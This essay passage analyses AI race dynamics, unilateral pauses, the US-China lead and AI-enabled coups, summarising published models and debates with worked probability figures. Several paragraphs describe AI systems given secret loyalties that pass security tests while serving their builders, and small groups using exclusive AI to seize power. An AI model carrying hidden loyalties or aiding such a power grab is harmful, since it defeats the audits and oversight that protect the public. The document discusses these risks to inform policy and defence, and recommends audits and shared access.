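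Anyone planning a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or expose the plot. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is less than one in 20,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance of secrecy rises to about 82%.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists three ways AI could help people stage a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so military robots might pass security tests and still serve whoever built them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

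Exclusive access is the danger that depends most directly on speed. Suppose a company uses its newest model internally for three months before anyone else gets an equally good one. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, insiders have about a 1.8-fold advantage. If it grows a hundredfold, the same three months give them a 3.2-fold advantage. Robert Wiblin's (2025) interview with Davidson about such coups covered risk factors including the speed of improvement, automated AI research and a lack of transparency.

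A plotter could hide a secret loyalty in a model whether progress is slow or fast. Slow progress would give auditors more time to find it, but would also give the plotter more time to spread it. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying this way requires several companies near the frontier, which fast progress and secret research might prevent.

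### Why racers take risks

The prospect of lasting power gives competitors a reason to hurry. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled the consequences in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

score = skill − care

The winner's AI then avoids a disaster with a probability equal to the winner's care. Teams in the model also differ in enmity, which is how much they would mind a rival's success. Enmity is 1 if losing to a safe rival is as bad for the team as a disaster, and 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins.

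When teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses

care = lead in skill ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's care is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the team in second place could win by being reckless, and would prefer to. With an enmity of 0.5, care rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

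A large lead therefore makes the winner safer in this model. More teams and more enmity can increase the danger. So can information, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its safety work. If a steep curve turned the same six months into a larger lead in skill, the leader could be more careful and still win. It would also be more powerful after winning, which the model doesn't count as a danger.

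The length of the race matters too. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models teams that choose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and that copy each other's successful strategies. When a team can win quickly, the final prize outweighs what teams earn along the way, and those that ignore safety tend to win, leaving society worse off. A prize of 1,000 points is worth 100 points a round over ten rounds but only 1 point a round over a thousand. In a long race, ordinary profits and the chance of being caught behaving unsafely matter more.

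In Han and colleagues' model, some races don't need regulation. Teams sometimes choose safety without being forced to, when the danger to themselves is high enough, and in some long races society would benefit if they took more risks. But a steep rise in capability near the endpoint makes the race short, and unsafe teams do best in short races.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study a leading state and a laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Both can trade safety for speed, and the danger they create depends on the gap between them, the technology, and how much each minds losing. A wide gap may calm the leader, but it can make the laggard desperate. Suppose the laggard has a 2% chance of winning if it is careful and 20% if it is reckless. It may well be reckless if it expects that losing the race would end its independence, but probably won't be if it expects a tolerable future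 under the leader.

These models assume that winning is very valuable. The philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that people who think racing is in a country's own interest underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. If governments accepted this argument, they would have less incentive to race, even without trusting each other more.

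*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how people behave when they play out such a race. In the game, *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and AI companies. Over 43 games in four years, its facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Because the game's designers chose its rules, the facilitators' observations show which problems players tend to run into, but not how likely those problems are in reality. The paper also doesn't compare games that differ only in how fast AI progresses.

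### Should the leader stop?

A company with a large lead could use it to pause just before the most dangerous step. Scott Alexander, the writer of Astral Codex Ten, defends this as a fallback in *Against SURA* (2026). His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. If that fails, his Plan C is for the companies that care most about alignment to stay ahead, agree among themselves to pause at the last moment, and spend their joint lead on alignment research. They would release superintelligence just before a less careful company overtook them. The pause would come this late so that researchers could work with AI that is nearly superintelligent.

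Alexander uses the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that companies, their employees and even whole countries must stop work on dangerous AI whatever anyone else does. He objects that this could ruin Plan C while barely improving the chances of Plan A.

The length of the pause under Plan C depends on the company's lead in time, so a steeper curve doesn't make it longer. A company six months ahead can pause for at most six months, whether that lead is worth 7 points or 14. In the pseudonymous post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month. Even the shortest and most productive stage of Bostrom's model pause lasted more than three months.

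In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C is equivalent to openly racing for dominance. Both start from the belief that because powerful AI is dangerous, the right people should build it first. Each side in a conflict tends to believe that it is the right one, so the world would be worse off if everyone followed this rule. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeats that he would much prefer a mutual pause, but accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one. Buterin's objection remains strong in the race models, where each team cuts corners because it suspects the others will.

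Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company announce that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments too. The company would keep its staff and move them to alignment and to improving its products. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, it would resume training.

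A company can define such a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving argues that promising to pause if others do would be no easier, because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had met the condition, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

A failed pause loses more capability when progress is faster. If a company with a six-month lead pauses for two months and nobody follows, it resumes with a four-month lead. If capability rises 14 points a year, the company loses about 2.3 points of its lead, and at twice that speed it loses 4.7. An early attempt, made while progress is slower, would therefore lose less, at least in capability. It would also show whether rivals are willing to stop, and leave time to try something else if they are not.

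Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that people should prepare for failure. But he thinks reasonable calls for companies to stop would, if anything, help even Plan C, and he argues that racing ahead uses up time. If racing does use up time, a careful company that races for a lead may bring the dangerous moment closer for everyone, including itself. Nobody has tested any of this with a real pause, since OpenAI made its two halts in response to accidents and didn't ask competitors to follow.

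### America and China

A pause by American companies would reduce their lead over China. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If capability scores rise by 14 points a year, a seven-month lead is about 8 points, and at twice that speed it is about 16. Such comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they may miss stronger ones that either side keeps private. They also don't count chips, factories or armies.

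A seven-month lead could be long enough for a short pause of the kind Irving wants, but not for the many years of slowdown Lifland wants. If China kept going, a longer American pause would use up most or all of the lead.

China might gain less than a month for every month that America paused. As Lifland and colleagues point out, its companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If copying accounts for a third of their progress, a six-month American pause would shorten the lead by four months. Their progress would slow less at first, because they could keep copying existing models.

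This also makes racing a less effective way to stay ahead than it looks. If American companies sped up, some of the extra progress would reach China through the same channels. Better security would preserve more of the lead without speeding up development, but an American slowdown would then no longer slow China down.

### Is it safer to spread power out?

The late-fast path is the most likely to concentrate power by the end, especially if companies keep their research secret. A steady path keeps leads smaller throughout. The early-fast path gives rivals eight slow years to catch up, unless someone has made a lead from the first two years permanent. Slowing down only the leader also spreads power out, whatever the shape of the curve, but it may put a less careful developer in front.

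If power stays spread out, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect in a slow takeoff, people may have more time to make AI safe. But there are also more developers who could cause an accident. Suppose a single project has a 10% chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe and a 10% chance of using its AI to seize power permanently. The chance of at least one of these is 19%. If five projects keep one another from seizing power, and each has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, the total is 18.5%, only slightly lower. If competition raises each project's chance of an accident to 6%, the total is almost 27%.

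But people can spread control without adding competitors. Forethought's report on coups recommends that AI projects share their most capable systems with several parties, so that nobody has exclusive use of them. Even if only one or two projects trained new models, courts, legislatures and rival agencies could each use the same model, and independent auditors could check it for hidden loyalties. In the example, if such checks cut a single project's chance of seizing power from 10% to 2%, the total risk would fall from 19% to about 12%. This requires institutions strong enough to get access from the people who control the leading project before their lead makes them impossible to overrule.
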